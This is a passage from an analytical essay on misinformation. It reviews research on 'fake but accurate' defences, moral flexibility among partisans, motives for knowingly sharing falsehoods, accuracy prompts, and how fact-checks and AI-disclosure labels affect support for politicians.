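If people share things for their gist, a correction should work better when it addresses the gist. *The role of mental representation in sharing misinformation online* (Broniatowski, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) tested this using fuzzy-trace theory, the theory of memory and decision-making that the distinction between gist and verbatim comes from. The theory predicts that people decide mostly on a message's simple bottom-line meaning and share messages whose meaning touches something they value. Since most people value truth, it also predicts that they will prefer to share what they believe is true.

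Two of the four studies used Facebook data to test whether texts with signs of a clear gist were shared more. In the other two, which were experiments, some participants read an explanation of why a misleading article was false, others read only that it was false, and others got detailed information and had to draw their own conclusion. The explanation reduced people's intentions to share the article and, in the final experiment, their endorsement of it.

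This is more hopeful than the rest of the literature on deeper truths, because it suggests that many people will drop a false story once they understand what is wrong with its main point. But the experiments used articles whose main point was false. Fact-checkers can't give such an explanation when a fabricated item comes with a general claim that is true or debatable. Kremer, for example, was right that Hurricane Helene caused suffering.

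An AI label corrects only the belief that a camera recorded the scene, and people who defend an image as fake but accurate have already given up that belief.

### Moral flexibility

The experiments with advertisements and CVs show that people can excuse a falsehood they recognise. In *When Truth Trumps Facts*, Kim, Hahl and colleagues (2024) ask how common this is in party politics. They distinguish two ways a voter can defend a politician's false statement. Factual flexibility means treating the statement as factually correct, through bias or lack of effort. Moral flexibility means excusing it on the grounds that it serves a higher purpose, while demanding facts from the other side.

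They ran six online surveys of American voters, five in the last two and a half years of Trump's first administration and one in spring 2023. They recruited participants through Prolific or a similar service, CloudResearch. In each survey, people read a divisive statement by a politician and a note that an independent fact-checking organisation had found it non-factual. One statement was Trump's post claiming that criminals and "unknown Middle Easterners" were mixed into a caravan of migrants heading for the border.

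Participants then answered three questions:

- Was the statement based on objective evidence or on subjective impressions?
- Was the statement true?
- Was it more important for the statement to rest on objective evidence or to "send the right message about American priorities"?

The first question measures factual flexibility, since someone who calls a debunked statement evidence-based is bending the facts. The third measures moral flexibility through the standard people want to apply. The second links the two, because people who deny that a statement rests on evidence but still call it true seem to have another kind of truth in mind. The Rice Business article *Flexible Morals*, published by Kim's university, gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale across the five surveys that used statements by Trump.

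| Group | Based on objective evidence | True |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 3.65 | 5.2 |
| Non-supporters | about 2.75 | 2.2 |

Supporters rated Trump's statements about 1.5 points higher for truth than for evidence, while non-supporters rated them about half a point lower for truth. The gap between the groups was 0.9 points on evidence and 3.0 on truth. If supporters had simply mistaken the statements for well-documented facts, the two gaps should have been about the same size.

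#### Democrats do it too

Two of the surveys compared statements by a Republican and a Democrat. One of the Democratic statements was a post in which Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made the highly misleading claim that police brutality was a leading cause of death for young men "across the board" in the United States. Democrats were more inclined than Republicans to judge the post by its message, averaging 2.13 against 3.53 on a seven-point scale where lower answers favored the message. When the speaker was a Republican, Republicans were more inclined to judge the statement by its message. The effect was slightly stronger among Republican voters.

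Kim describes each party as "insisting" on factuality from its opponents, but that seems too strong for the Ocasio-Cortez results. Democrats scored lower than Republicans, so low numbers must favour the message over evidence. Republicans cared more about evidence than Democrats did, but if the scale ran from 1 to 7, their score of 3.53 was still slightly on the message side of the midpoint.

The clearest case of someone knowingly defending a false claim comes from a Biden voter. Joe Biden had said, wrongly, that COVID vaccines stopped the spread of the disease "to anyone else". The voter wrote that most people know no vaccine can completely stop transmission, and that Biden was using strong, positive language to encourage people to do the right thing. This voter would have learned nothing from a fact-check, because they already knew the claim was false. *For many Americans, facts are less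 important than deep moral “truths”* (Kim, Hahl and colleagues, 2024) quotes another Democratic respondent, who wrote that it is sometimes more important for a leader "to send the right message".

#### What the surveys can't tell

The evidence question is about where a statement came from, and the truth question is about whether it is right, so people can answer them differently without appealing to a deeper truth. A Trump supporter might think that Trump had no evidence about the caravan and was guessing, but that he guessed correctly, since any crowd of several thousand people probably includes some criminals. That person would rate the statement low on evidence and high on truth while believing it literally. Some of the 1.5-point difference may come from people like this.

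The meaning of "true" can also vary. *The intentions of information sources* (2023) starts from the question of what people consider true, rather than whether they can spot it. According to its title, a source's intentions can affect this. If so, some supporters who called Trump's statements true may have meant that he was sincere or on their side.

The question about standards avoids these problems because people state directly whether evidence or the message matters more. But they answer after seeing which side the speaker is on and reading that the facts are wrong. Anyone who wants to defend their candidate then has only one good option, which is to say that the message matters more. The answers are therefore better evidence that people will use the deeper-truth defence than that this defence led them to support the statement.

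Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Reveals Voter Moral Justifications for Politicians' Misstatements* that the researchers list three limits to their work. They studied only one kind of misinformation, divisive statements by party politicians. They used new measures with no track record. Their samples also weren't nationally representative, so the averages can't be used to estimate what share of Americans are morally flexible.

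The stolen-election claim is an awkward case for them. Davis calls it an exception because the Trump voters in that survey mostly treated his fraud claims as grounded in objective evidence. In their own article, Kim and colleagues present the same survey as a striking example of moral flexibility, since many of these voters also felt that the claim captured a real wrong done to them. Both descriptions can be right if people believed the claim and also valued its message. But people who believe the claim don't need to defend it as true in a deeper sense, and Graham and Yair's work suggests that most people who endorse it do believe it. Trump stated the claim as fact, with specific numbers of dead voters and illegal ballots, and people appear to have taken it as fact.

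### Why an obvious liar can seem authentic

Moral flexibility explains why voters excuse a politician's falsehood. In their earlier paper, *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (2018), Oliver Hahl, Minjae Kim and Ezra Zuckerman Sivan tried to explain why a blatant falsehood can even make a politician seem *more* authentic when everybody recognises it as a lie, including the people who cheer it.

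A lie that the audience knows is false can't be an attempt to deceive them. Hahl and his co-authors treat it as a public violation of the rule that politicians should tell the truth. How people react depends on what they think of the established politicians who uphold that rule. People who think the system is basically fair see the speaker as just a liar, but to those who think it is rigged against them, breaking its rules in public looks like proof that he doesn't belong to it. He has offended the establishment so badly that he could hardly go back to it, which makes his promise to fight for outsiders more believable.

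"The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue" (Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) describes two situations in which a group might see the political system as illegitimate. In one, the people in power claim to represent everyone but serve themselves. In the other, they seem to favour newer or rising groups over people who thought the country was theirs. In two online experiments about a made-up college election, participants found the lying candidate authentic when they belonged to his side and had reason to think the system was illegitimate. Being on his side wasn't enough by itself.

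Using a made-up college election helped because participants had no long-held feelings about the candidates, but it also meant they had nothing at stake. The experiments show that a grievance is enough to produce the effect in a simple setting, but not how much of any real politician's appeal comes from it.

The theory implies that labelling a fake might make it more appealing to aggrieved voters. If supporters like the violation, a prominent notice from a platform or a fact-checker makes it more obvious and adds an establishment body for them to annoy. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and it could apply only to people who already knew the item was fake.

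Politicians increasingly talk as if honesty meant sincerity. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2023) analysed Twitter posts by members of Congress between 2011 and 2022. It separated "fact speaking", which appeals to evidence, from "belief speaking", which is about saying what you really think. Belief speaking became more prominent over the period. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief speaking was associated with a 12.8-point drop in the quality of the news sources they shared, as rated by the company NewsGuard. There was no such link among Democrats. A voter who admires people for speaking their mind may see nothing dishonest in a sincere politician sharing a fake picture.

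### Two cases from 2026

#### Paxton's synthetic opponent

Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Texas Senate seat in 2026, released an advert featuring a realistic AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. In *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, Walker (2026) reports that the synthetic Talarico recited remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity. The real Talarico had made similar remarks, but the advert combined them, changed some of the wording and sometimes left out the context.

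Paxton's advert is a much better candidate for "fake but accurate" than most AI fakes, because it stuck close enough to the record that a supporter could say, with some justification, that it presented Talarico's views. By contrast, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that earlier that summer a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity had published AI adverts in which Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*, with lyrics nobody could mistake for a quotation.

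Whether the advert's lines were true to what Talarico meant depends on the context it removed. Clinton's statement about Lewinsky shows how accurate words can give a false impression, and cutting a remark out of a longer argument is one of the easiest ways to create one. If a missing sentence changed Talarico's meaning, the advert misrepresented him even where it quoted him accurately. Where it also changed his words, viewers couldn't judge whether it had kept the gist, because they never heard the original. A proper defence of the advert would need to compare each line with the full remark.

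The real remarks were available, so Paxton didn't need the synthetic Talarico to report them. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own. The fake added a face and a voice delivering the lines, and that delivery never happened. But the philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker that negative feelings about a public figure can persist even when voters recognise an advert as synthetic, which fits the Pelosi deepfake study.

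#### The White House photograph

In January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. The White House then posted a version of it in which she is sobbing. When people objected, Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, replied on X that law enforcement would continue and that "the memes will continue".

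By calling the picture a meme, Dorr implied that it had never been a statement of fact, so nobody could fault it for being false. That is different from claiming that it was true in a deeper sense. His defence would be fair for a cartoon, but it is weak here. A government account posted a realistically altered news photograph about a real arrest, and many viewers would naturally take it for a record of what happened.

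The alteration added only Levy Armstrong's tears to the genuine photograph of her arrest, and she had not broken down in tears. A supporter might offer the gist defence on the White House's behalf and say that the picture conveys a truth about lawbreakers facing consequences, but the genuine photograph already showed that. The tears don't make any broader fact about her arrest clearer.

### Does the argument work?

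The weak point of "fake but accurate" is the third step, that spreading a fabricated item is acceptable if it represents something real. People often accept a version of this. Newspapers print courtroom sketches, documentaries use actors, and charities tell the story of an invented family with troubles typical of the people they help. None of this is dishonest when the audience knows what it is looking at. Kremer could have kept her picture and labeled it an AI illustration of what families in the flood were going through.

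We can test whether someone is really defending a gist by asking if they would accept the word "illustration" written across the picture. If only the larger point matters, the label should make no difference. Someone who objects to it wants the picture to persuade people, as a photograph would, that a particular thing happened. The Biden voter's defence also depends on what the audience knows. It works if most people understood that Biden was exaggerating, but fails for anyone who took him literally and visited a frail relative after being vaccinated.

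People who share a fabricated image may have read the fact-check, but they usually can't assume their audience has. If the image is realistic, some people in any large audience will believe it shows a real event.

Like the deepfake confession in the bribery example, fabricated instances add no evidence for the general claim, however many there are. But a viewer who half remembers ten fabricated pictures may feel that the problem is everywhere. If the general claim is true, the evidence for it has to come from somewhere else, and sharing that evidence would be better.

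This is hardest to accept when no recording of the real event exists. The best case for an invented image is that much of what happens in prisons, private homes or war zones goes unfilmed, and a reconstruction may be the only way to make people pay attention to it. Even then, the proof comes from the testimony, and a caption saying so would protect the witnesses from being dismissed along with the picture. The Nation thought the reporting on Bush had suffered in a similar way, when arguments about typefaces drew attention away from the rest of the story.

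Gist claims are also very hard to prove wrong. IEDP's *The Spreading of Nuanced Truth*, a summary of the review by Langdon and colleagues, observes that general claims are harder to falsify than specific ones, so disagreements about gist are harder to settle. Anyone could check Trump's figure of $500 billion and see that it was wrong. But a defender who claims only that "the deficit is large", without saying in advance what size would count as large, can always find that the real number is large enough. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (Effron et al., 2024) suggests that people's ability to excuse whom they like "may be limited only by their imaginations".

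The Killian memos show how a claim can shrink as the evidence for it weakens. The memos were first presented as proof that Bush had disobeyed a direct order. By the time their defenders were calling them accurate, the remaining claim was that Killian had been unhappy with him. Either claim could be described as the substance of the memos, but voters might reasonably care much more about a disobeyed order than about Killian's unhappiness.

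A defender can avoid this by stating the gist as a claim that could be false. "The deficit is over $300 billion" was true in 2015, and it makes Trump's point without his number. Instead of "emblematic", a defender could say "children were stranded by the flood", which a reporter can check. If the specific claim is true, the defender can share it without the fabrication. If they can't think of one, the deeper truth may be little more than a feeling about the other side.

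Kim and colleagues' results suggest another check: imagining the same defence coming from an opponent. A Republican who excuses the weeping photograph could ask whether they would accept an altered picture of a Republican official in tears, posted by a Democratic White House as a meme. The surveys suggest that many voters in both parties would fail this check, though that wouldn't prove the argument wrong, since people apply good principles inconsistently too.

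## Why do people share what they do not believe?

Someone who defends a fabrication as true in spirit has at least considered whether it is true. Many people share false stories without asking that question, and others share stories they know are false without defending them. People can enjoy the rewards of sharing, such as attention from friends or the pleasure of embarrassing an opponent, without believing what they post. The main explanations for this behaviour differ in what they predict people will do when they learn that an item is false.

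| Explanation | State of mind when sharing | If the sharer learns the item is false |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Believes it | Stops |
| Inattention | Hasn't considered whether it is true | Stops |
| Social reward | May know it is false | Carries on while the audience responds well |
| Partisan animosity | Cares more about hurting the other side | Carries on while it still does damage |
| Wish to disrupt | May know it is false, or not care | Carries on |
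| Habit | Hardly thinks at all | Carries on unless something interrupts the routine |

### Inattention

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines from social media, half of them true and half false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the rest said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group called true headlines accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones. The second group was only 6 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones, but 19 points more willing to share headlines that suited their own party than headlines that did not. One false headline was about the arrest of more than 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 16% of the Republicans who judged its accuracy believed it, but 51% of the Republicans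 in the sharing group said they would consider sharing it.

Each participant answered only one question, either whether the headline was true or whether they would share it, so the people deciding whether to share may never have considered whether it was true. The results therefore don't show that about a third of Republicans were ready to spread something they knew was false.

Another experiment in the same paper put the questions together. It used 24 headlines and 398 people who said they would consider sharing political content on Facebook. A control group said how likely they were to share each headline, while a second group rated each headline's accuracy immediately before answering. Let *C* be the proportion of false headlines that the control group would share, *T* the proportion that the second group would share, and *a* the fraction of the second group's false shares that the sharer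 had rated accurate. The researchers divided the control group's false shares like this:

- Inattention = (*C* − *T*) / *C* = 51.2%
- Confusion = *a* × *T* / *C* = 33.1%
- Deliberate sharing = (1 − *a*) × *T* / *C* = 15.8%

For every 100 false headlines that the control group would have shared, people who had to judge accuracy first would have shared about 49, of which they had rated 33 accurate and 16 inaccurate. Deliberate sharing was a minority mainly because about half of the sharing disappeared once people had to think about accuracy. Among the remaining shares, about one in three was deliberate.

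The 16% is a rough figure, with a confidence interval from 11% to 22%. The researchers thought of this analysis only after collecting the data, although they got equivalent results in two separate samples. A bigger problem is that people who have just told a researcher that a headline is inaccurate may be embarrassed to say they would share it. The method counts anyone who holds back as inattentive, so it could understate deliberate sharing. It could also overstate it, because it treats "not very accurate" as a judgement that the headline is false, and some of the 16% may only have had doubts.

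Inattention also can't explain why Amy Kremer left the puppy picture up after people had questioned where it came from.

#### Accuracy prompts

If people share false stories because they forget to think about accuracy, a reminder to do so should help. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* points out that these reminders, which researchers call accuracy prompts, should have very little effect on people who share falsehoods knowingly, since they already realise the content is inaccurate. The prompts therefore test whether forgetting explains the sharing, as well as offering a remedy.

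In two of Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, participants first rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline. This lowered their willingness to share false headlines by 5 to 6 points on a 100-point scale but barely changed their willingness to share true ones. The drop was largest for headlines that other people had found least believable, which fits the idea that participants could have spotted the falsehoods if they had thought about it.

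The researchers then sent a similar question by private message to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources these users shared rose by 0.007 from a baseline of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 2%, or nearly 5% if the estimate covers only the days on which users would have posted. The message improved the quality of plain retweets but not of posts to which users had added their own words. The experiment measured real behaviour, but it provides little evidence about fabricated content, because the researchers scored whole news sites and fewer than 1% of the links went to sites they classed as fake news.

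Later tests have had mixed results. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. Making users aware of misinformation was more effective than the other measures tested, including fact-checking and an extra click to confirm a share. The review *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) calls the evidence for accuracy prompts convincing and cites a field study on Facebook and Twitter.

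But *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that the prompt had only a small benefit among 785 Americans who share political content. It widened the gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines by 0.14 points on a six-point scale, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The prompt had no effect in a broader sample that included people who never share political news.

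Recent studies of teenagers also have mixed results. In *Trust issues*, a 2025 study, a prompt made older adolescents, but not younger ones, more discerning about which websites they would share. *Good news or bad news*, also from 2025, reports a relatively large drop in high school students' willingness to share misinformation and a smaller drop for true information. However, the prompt in that study told students that positive stories were more likely to be false, so it gave them a clue as well as a reminder. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a 2026 study of Chinese readers, found that people were less willing to share a debunked claim when they had correctly judged it false. They had made that judgement just beforehand, so they may have been reluctant to contradict themselves.

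Overall, inattention explains a good deal of casual sharing, but a short reminder removes only a little of it.

### Social reward

The clearest evidence that people knowingly share falsehoods comes from experiments that changed what participants gained by sharing them. In *Beyond belief*, Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer (2022) ran a pilot and three preregistered experiments with 4,128 people. In *Why People Share Conspiracy Theories Even When They Know They Are Untrue*, Ren and Schweitzer report that 40% of participants admitted they would be willing to share conspiracy theories they knew were untrue.

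In one experiment, some participants could earn a bonus for posts that would attract likes or comments, and others could earn one for accurate posts. Nearly half of those paid for engagement shared conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the Moon landing was fake. Almost everyone paid for accuracy shared factual posts, so confusion about what was true can't account for much of the difference. In another experiment, people posted on a simulated social network over several rounds. When conspiracy theories earned more likes than factual news, the percentage of participants who shared them almost doubled within a few rounds.

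The bonus is also the weak point of the first experiment. Researchers who pay people to attract likes have more or less told them what the task is, and participants may have treated it as a game. The simulated network avoids this problem, but Ren and Schweitzer acknowledge that sharing misinformation there harmed a person's reputation less than it would on a real platform. A user whose colleagues see a post about a fake Moon landing has more to lose, unless the colleagues take it as a joke.

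People may also share a story because of how others will react. Lawson and his colleagues found that Twitter users who didn't share the same fake news as their contacts later interacted less with them, and that people who feared such consequences were more likely to share fake news (PsyPost, *People share fake news because they don't want to be ostracized*, 2023). The researchers left open whether these people know the story is false or come to believe it. For partisan news in general, Marie and Petersen found in a Twitter study and two online experiments that thinking one's audience shares one's politics is a key driver of sharing (*Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, 2025).

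### Partisan animosity

A partisan may share a story because it makes opponents look bad, giving little thought to whether it is true. *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) linked survey answers from about 2,300 American Twitter users to what they had posted. About 4% of their links to national news sites (3,269 of 85,344) led to sites with a history of publishing fake news. People who reported hating the other party were the most likely to share those links. Political knowledge and scores on a test of reflective thinking were largely unrelated to sharing them.

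Three of the researchers write in Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news* that the same hostility also predicted how much mainstream news people shared. On this account, partisans want material to use against opponents and take it from any source they can find. They suspect that Republicans shared more fake news partly because mainstream outlets supplied less criticism of Democrats.

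Unlike most of this research, the study measured behaviour, but it didn't measure whether people believed the stories they shared. Someone who hates Democrats may find bad news about them easy to believe. The findings don't rule out inattention either, because people who do well on a reasoning test can still scroll carelessly.

Calianos and colleagues tested whether hostility causes people to share false news. Before rating any headlines, each participant played a money game with a fictional member of the opposing party, who either sent them $8 in each round or sent nothing. The generous partner reduced participants' hostility towards the other party relative to their own by nearly 5 points, enough to undo about seven years of its growth in the United States. Willingness to share false news did not change significantly, rising by 0.12 points on the six-point scale.

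This weakens the case for animosity as a cause but doesn't settle the question. A drop of 5 points is only 0.15 standard deviations, and two pleasant rounds of a game may not reduce the kind of hatred that leads someone to post fake stories every day.

### The wish to disrupt

Some people may share falsehoods because they want to cause disorder, whichever party suffers. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux call this trait "need for chaos", and in 2023 they found that people who scored high on it were more likely to share false information. Calianos and colleagues describe the trait as general dissatisfaction with the political system combined with a desire to destroy it. Corrections should matter least under this explanation, because a person who wants confusion has no reason to prefer true stories.

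VOX-Pol's *Some online conspiracy-spreaders don’t even believe the lies they’re spewing* gives an example from the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Somebody posted a made-up name for the gunman with a stolen photograph of an Italian sports blogger, apparently to harass the blogger. The post got more than 300,000 views on X, and conspiracy theorists spread it. Whoever started the rumour knew it was false, but many who repeated it probably didn't.

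The desire to cause disruption, known as "need for chaos", probably accounts for less sharing than party hostility does. Osmundsen and colleagues found "some support" for disruption as a motive and "strong support" for partisan polarisation. Researchers also measure need for chaos with questionnaires, and people who enjoy provoking others may exaggerate their answers for fun.

*Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media* looked at people who share political material to attack or manipulate others. In one study, those people were more likely to report having shared stories they knew were false, but in another, which measured actual sharing, the motive made no difference.

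### Habit

People who have shared thousands of posts may share the next one automatically, as soon as they see the button. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) reports four studies that tested this on more than 2,400 Facebook users. The studies measured habit by asking participants how far they agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do without thinking". According to Madrid (2023), writing for the University of Southern California, the 15% of participants with the strongest habits spread about 30% to 40% of the fake news.

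That figure partly reflects how much these people share. Anyone who shares a lot of headlines will account for a large part of the false ones shared, whatever their motive. The stronger evidence for habit is that frequent sharers also discriminated less between true and false headlines.

Ceylan and colleagues argued that thinking about accuracy doesn't deter habitual sharers. In the study behind this claim, 839 participants saw 16 headlines, and half of the participants judged the headlines' accuracy before deciding which to share. Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 evaluation by a group that checks psychology research, found that the data don't support the claim. People who judged accuracy first shared fewer headlines and chose them more carefully, and the study found no evidence that this benefit depended on habit. Habitual sharers still chose less carefully than others, but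 this gap doesn't show that judging accuracy failed to help them.

The evaluation also found that one of the four habit questions was mistakenly about *reading* news, and that the paper's "weak" sharers would have needed a score below the lowest possible. Ceylan and her co-authors dispute how serious these problems are. It remains plausible that people share out of habit, but this study is poor evidence that habitual sharers ignore accuracy.

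### Which motives could a label weaken?

A harm-based label that everyone noticed and believed would directly address inattention and confusion, which together accounted for about 84% of false shares in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment. That figure is an upper limit on the shares it could prevent, because some confused sharers would presumably find another reason to share once they knew the truth. An AI label might also make people stop and think, but it would reduce confusion less because it doesn't tell them whether the claim is false. Someone who shares out of habit may need an interruption more than information, so a notice that appears when they press "share" could work better than small print under a picture.

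When people share to win approval, a label matters mainly through its effect on their audience. If followers see it and respond with fewer likes, as people did in some experiments on AI labels, it can discourage even a sharer who already knew the item was fake. The label would have much less effect among friends who expect one another to pass the story on.

Labels do less to stop people who share out of hostility. An insulting fake picture of a politician is just as insulting with "made with AI" underneath it. A harm-based label might make the picture less useful for persuading undecided voters, but a committed partisan could switch to an equally unflattering true story. That would improve accuracy, but it wouldn't make anyone less hostile. People who want disorder have no obvious reason to care about either kind of label.

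### Would they really share it?

Most of these studies asked people what they *would* share. Pennycook and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that the headlines people say they would share are also shared more on social media. But that evidence compares headlines with one another, so it doesn't show that someone who says they won't share a labelled story will refrain from sharing it on a platform.

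Surveys could understate or overstate how much people share what they know is false. They leave out the friends, likes and running arguments that reward sharing, and participants may hide their willingness to share a known falsehood because they know a researcher is watching. As in the labelling experiments, participants also pay closer attention than they would on a real feed, so the prompts may look more effective than they are. Trolls, however, may claim to share more lies than they do.

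In a 2022 survey of 2,001 Americans, described in Brewminate's *Trolls, Polls, and False Political Information Online*, 14% said they share political information on social media that they believe is false. The survey counted people, however rarely they did this, while Pennycook and colleagues' 16% came from an experiment that counted shares of false headlines, so one figure doesn't confirm the other. A few very active people could produce most of the deliberate sharing.

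Field experiments avoid some of these problems, and their results have been less encouraging. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran adverts aimed at 967,640 users of Twitter, now X. Some users got a video about recognising emotional manipulation, and others got an unrelated one. The researchers expected the first group to share less from unreliable sources but reported null results, even though the video had worked in earlier tests. The video wasn't an accuracy prompt or a label, and many users may have scrolled past it.

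## Does being caught in a falsehood cost a politician support?

People who accept that a politician's claim is false can still vote for the politician, just as they can still share the claim. In experiments since 2015, fact-checks have changed supporters' minds about the claim quite easily but have had much less effect on their opinions of the politician, though that effect is not always zero.

### Accepting the correction and keeping the candidate

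In November 2015, while Donald Trump was seeking the Republican nomination, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues showed 1,776 Americans four true and four false statements from his campaign, including the false claim that vaccines cause autism (*Processing political misinformation*, 2017). Some participants read that Trump had made the statements, and others saw them without his name. Participants rated their belief in each statement from 0 to 10, read a short explanation of why it was true or false, and rated their belief again either immediately or a week later.

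The 323 Republicans who supported Trump believed the false claims less after the corrections, although some of that belief returned within a week. Their intention to vote for him fell only slightly, and whether the claims were attributed to him made no difference. The supporters who revised their beliefs most did not lose any more enthusiasm for him than the rest did.

A second experiment, with 960 people in July 2016, had much the same result, whether the corrections came from Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan website. Supporters' likelihood of voting for Trump fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Even that small drop may not be a response to the corrections, because Swire and colleagues defined supporters by their first rating, and people picked for a high score tend to score a little lower the next time, whatever they read in between. Among Republicans with low first ratings,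 the likelihood rose by 0.44 points, as you'd expect if some of the movement was noise.

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, examined claims central to Trump's 2016 campaign. In the first study, 1,203 people from the polling company Morning Consult's survey panel and 2,983 from Mechanical Turk each read one of five articles. One was about birdwatching. The other four covered Trump's convention speech, in which he described a country overrun by violent crime. Three of these four also included FBI figures showing a long decline in crime. In two of those three, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, disputed the figures, and in one of the two he also said that the FBI couldn't be trusted.

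Trump supporters accepted the fact-check. In the Morning Consult sample, their average belief about crime, on a scale where 5 meant that it had gone up a lot, was 4.17 after the uncorrected article and 3.31 after the corrected one. With Manafort's denial it was 3.62, so the denial may have won back some ground but nowhere near all of it. (They also rated the article less accurate and less fair when it contained the correction that had just changed their minds.)

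This is how the plain fact-check affected Trump supporters, compared with the uncorrected article. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Sample | Belief that crime had risen (5-point scale) | Opinion of Trump (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | −0.86 (−1.21 to −0.51) | −0.10 (−0.37 to 0.17) |
| Mechanical Turk | −0.97 (−1.26 to −0.68) | −0.21 (−0.46 to 0.04) |

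Neither change in opinion is statistically significant, and Nyhan and colleagues report no measurable effect on attitudes towards Trump. But both estimates are negative. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a drop of about 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.03. Opinions clearly moved far less than beliefs did, though the data don't rule out a drop.

The second study recruited 1,546 Mechanical Turk workers to watch the first presidential debate and surveyed them as soon as it ended. Half read a correction of Trump's claim that jobs were pouring out of Michigan and Ohio. Among his supporters, belief that unemployment had risen there fell by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Five days later, supporters who had seen the correction were less inclined than those who had not to say that Trump had won the debate, averaging about 0.54 compared with 0.69 on what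 appears to be a 0-to-1 scale. The two groups' votes hardly differed, at roughly 0.91 and 0.92.

Respondents did hold the correction against Trump when judging how he did that evening, but the study found no effect on their vote. It could have missed one, because only 527 people remained in the final wave, and the margin of error on the vote runs from a loss of about 7 supporters in 100 to a gain of about 5. A study this size could not detect a loss of two in 100, which could easily decide a close state.

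Trump was also an unusual politician to test. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage quoted by the American magazine Reason, that they did not fact-check Hillary Clinton and that Trump's reputation for exaggeration may have prepared his supporters to rationalise sticking with him.

### When the falsehoods pile up

Swire and colleagues showed people four true and four false claims by Trump. They worried that confirming the true claims might have offset any loss of support from debunking the false ones.

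Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018), in *Does truth matter to voters?*, tested this on 370 Australians, using real statements by Bill Shorten and Malcolm Turnbull, who then led the country's two main parties. Shorten, for instance, had claimed that nine in ten Australians commute for more than 90 minutes a day, when the true figure was below two in ten. Half the participants saw four false statements and four true ones, while the other half saw the same false statements but only one true one. Before and after reading fact-checks of the statements, participants rated how likely they were to vote for the politician, how warmly they felt towards him and how often he was accurate.

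Support for the politician didn't change among participants who saw a balance of true and false statements, but it fell among those who saw mostly falsehoods, whether or not the politician led the side they favoured. Feelings toward the politician dropped from 48 to 39 on a 100-point scale, which is a lot for an eight-minute survey.

In the American version of this test, a run of mostly false statements lowered feelings towards both the Republican and the Democratic politician, Trump and Bernie Sanders. Swire-Thompson, Ecker and colleagues (2019) call the effect "extremely small" in *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*. Aird and colleagues, who described the American results before they were published, put the drop at about two points out of 100, from 45 to 43.

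Aird and colleagues point to two reasons why Australians reacted so much more strongly than Americans. America is more polarised, and Americans already rated the other side's politician close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers find the gap more remarkable because Trump's falsehoods were bigger, but voters' expectations probably matter more than the size of the falsehood. Someone who already thinks Trump exaggerates constantly learns very little about him from four more examples, whereas an Australian with no firm view of Shorten's honesty learns quite a bit.

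In the Australian study, the researchers picked the statements, so the fact that four out of five were false doesn't show how often Shorten or Turnbull was wrong in general. Participants who marked them down for it may have been reading too much into a hand-picked sample. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to rate. Nyhan and colleagues cite a count in which more than 60% of the claims rated by PolitiFact and the Washington Post's fact-checker were mostly or totally false according to both, a share between those shown to Aird's two groups. Voters outside an experiment can also skip fact-checks, and nobody measured whether the nine-point drop lasted until the next day.

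### Candidates who disclose AI

All of these politicians made false statements in their own words. A candidate who runs an advert labelled as AI-made has admitted only to using AI, which may not be wrong. More than 30 American states had passed laws on AI in political adverts by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), and many of these laws require a notice on the advert.

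Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested two of the required notices on about 1,000 people (the figure is from Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*). Each participant watched two adverts for invented candidates in invented county commission races. The candidates were Republican, Democratic or of no stated party. Some adverts carried Florida's notice that generative AI had helped to make some or all of the video, some carried Michigan's notice that the video had been "manipulated by technical means and depicts speech or conduct that did not occur", and the rest had no notice.

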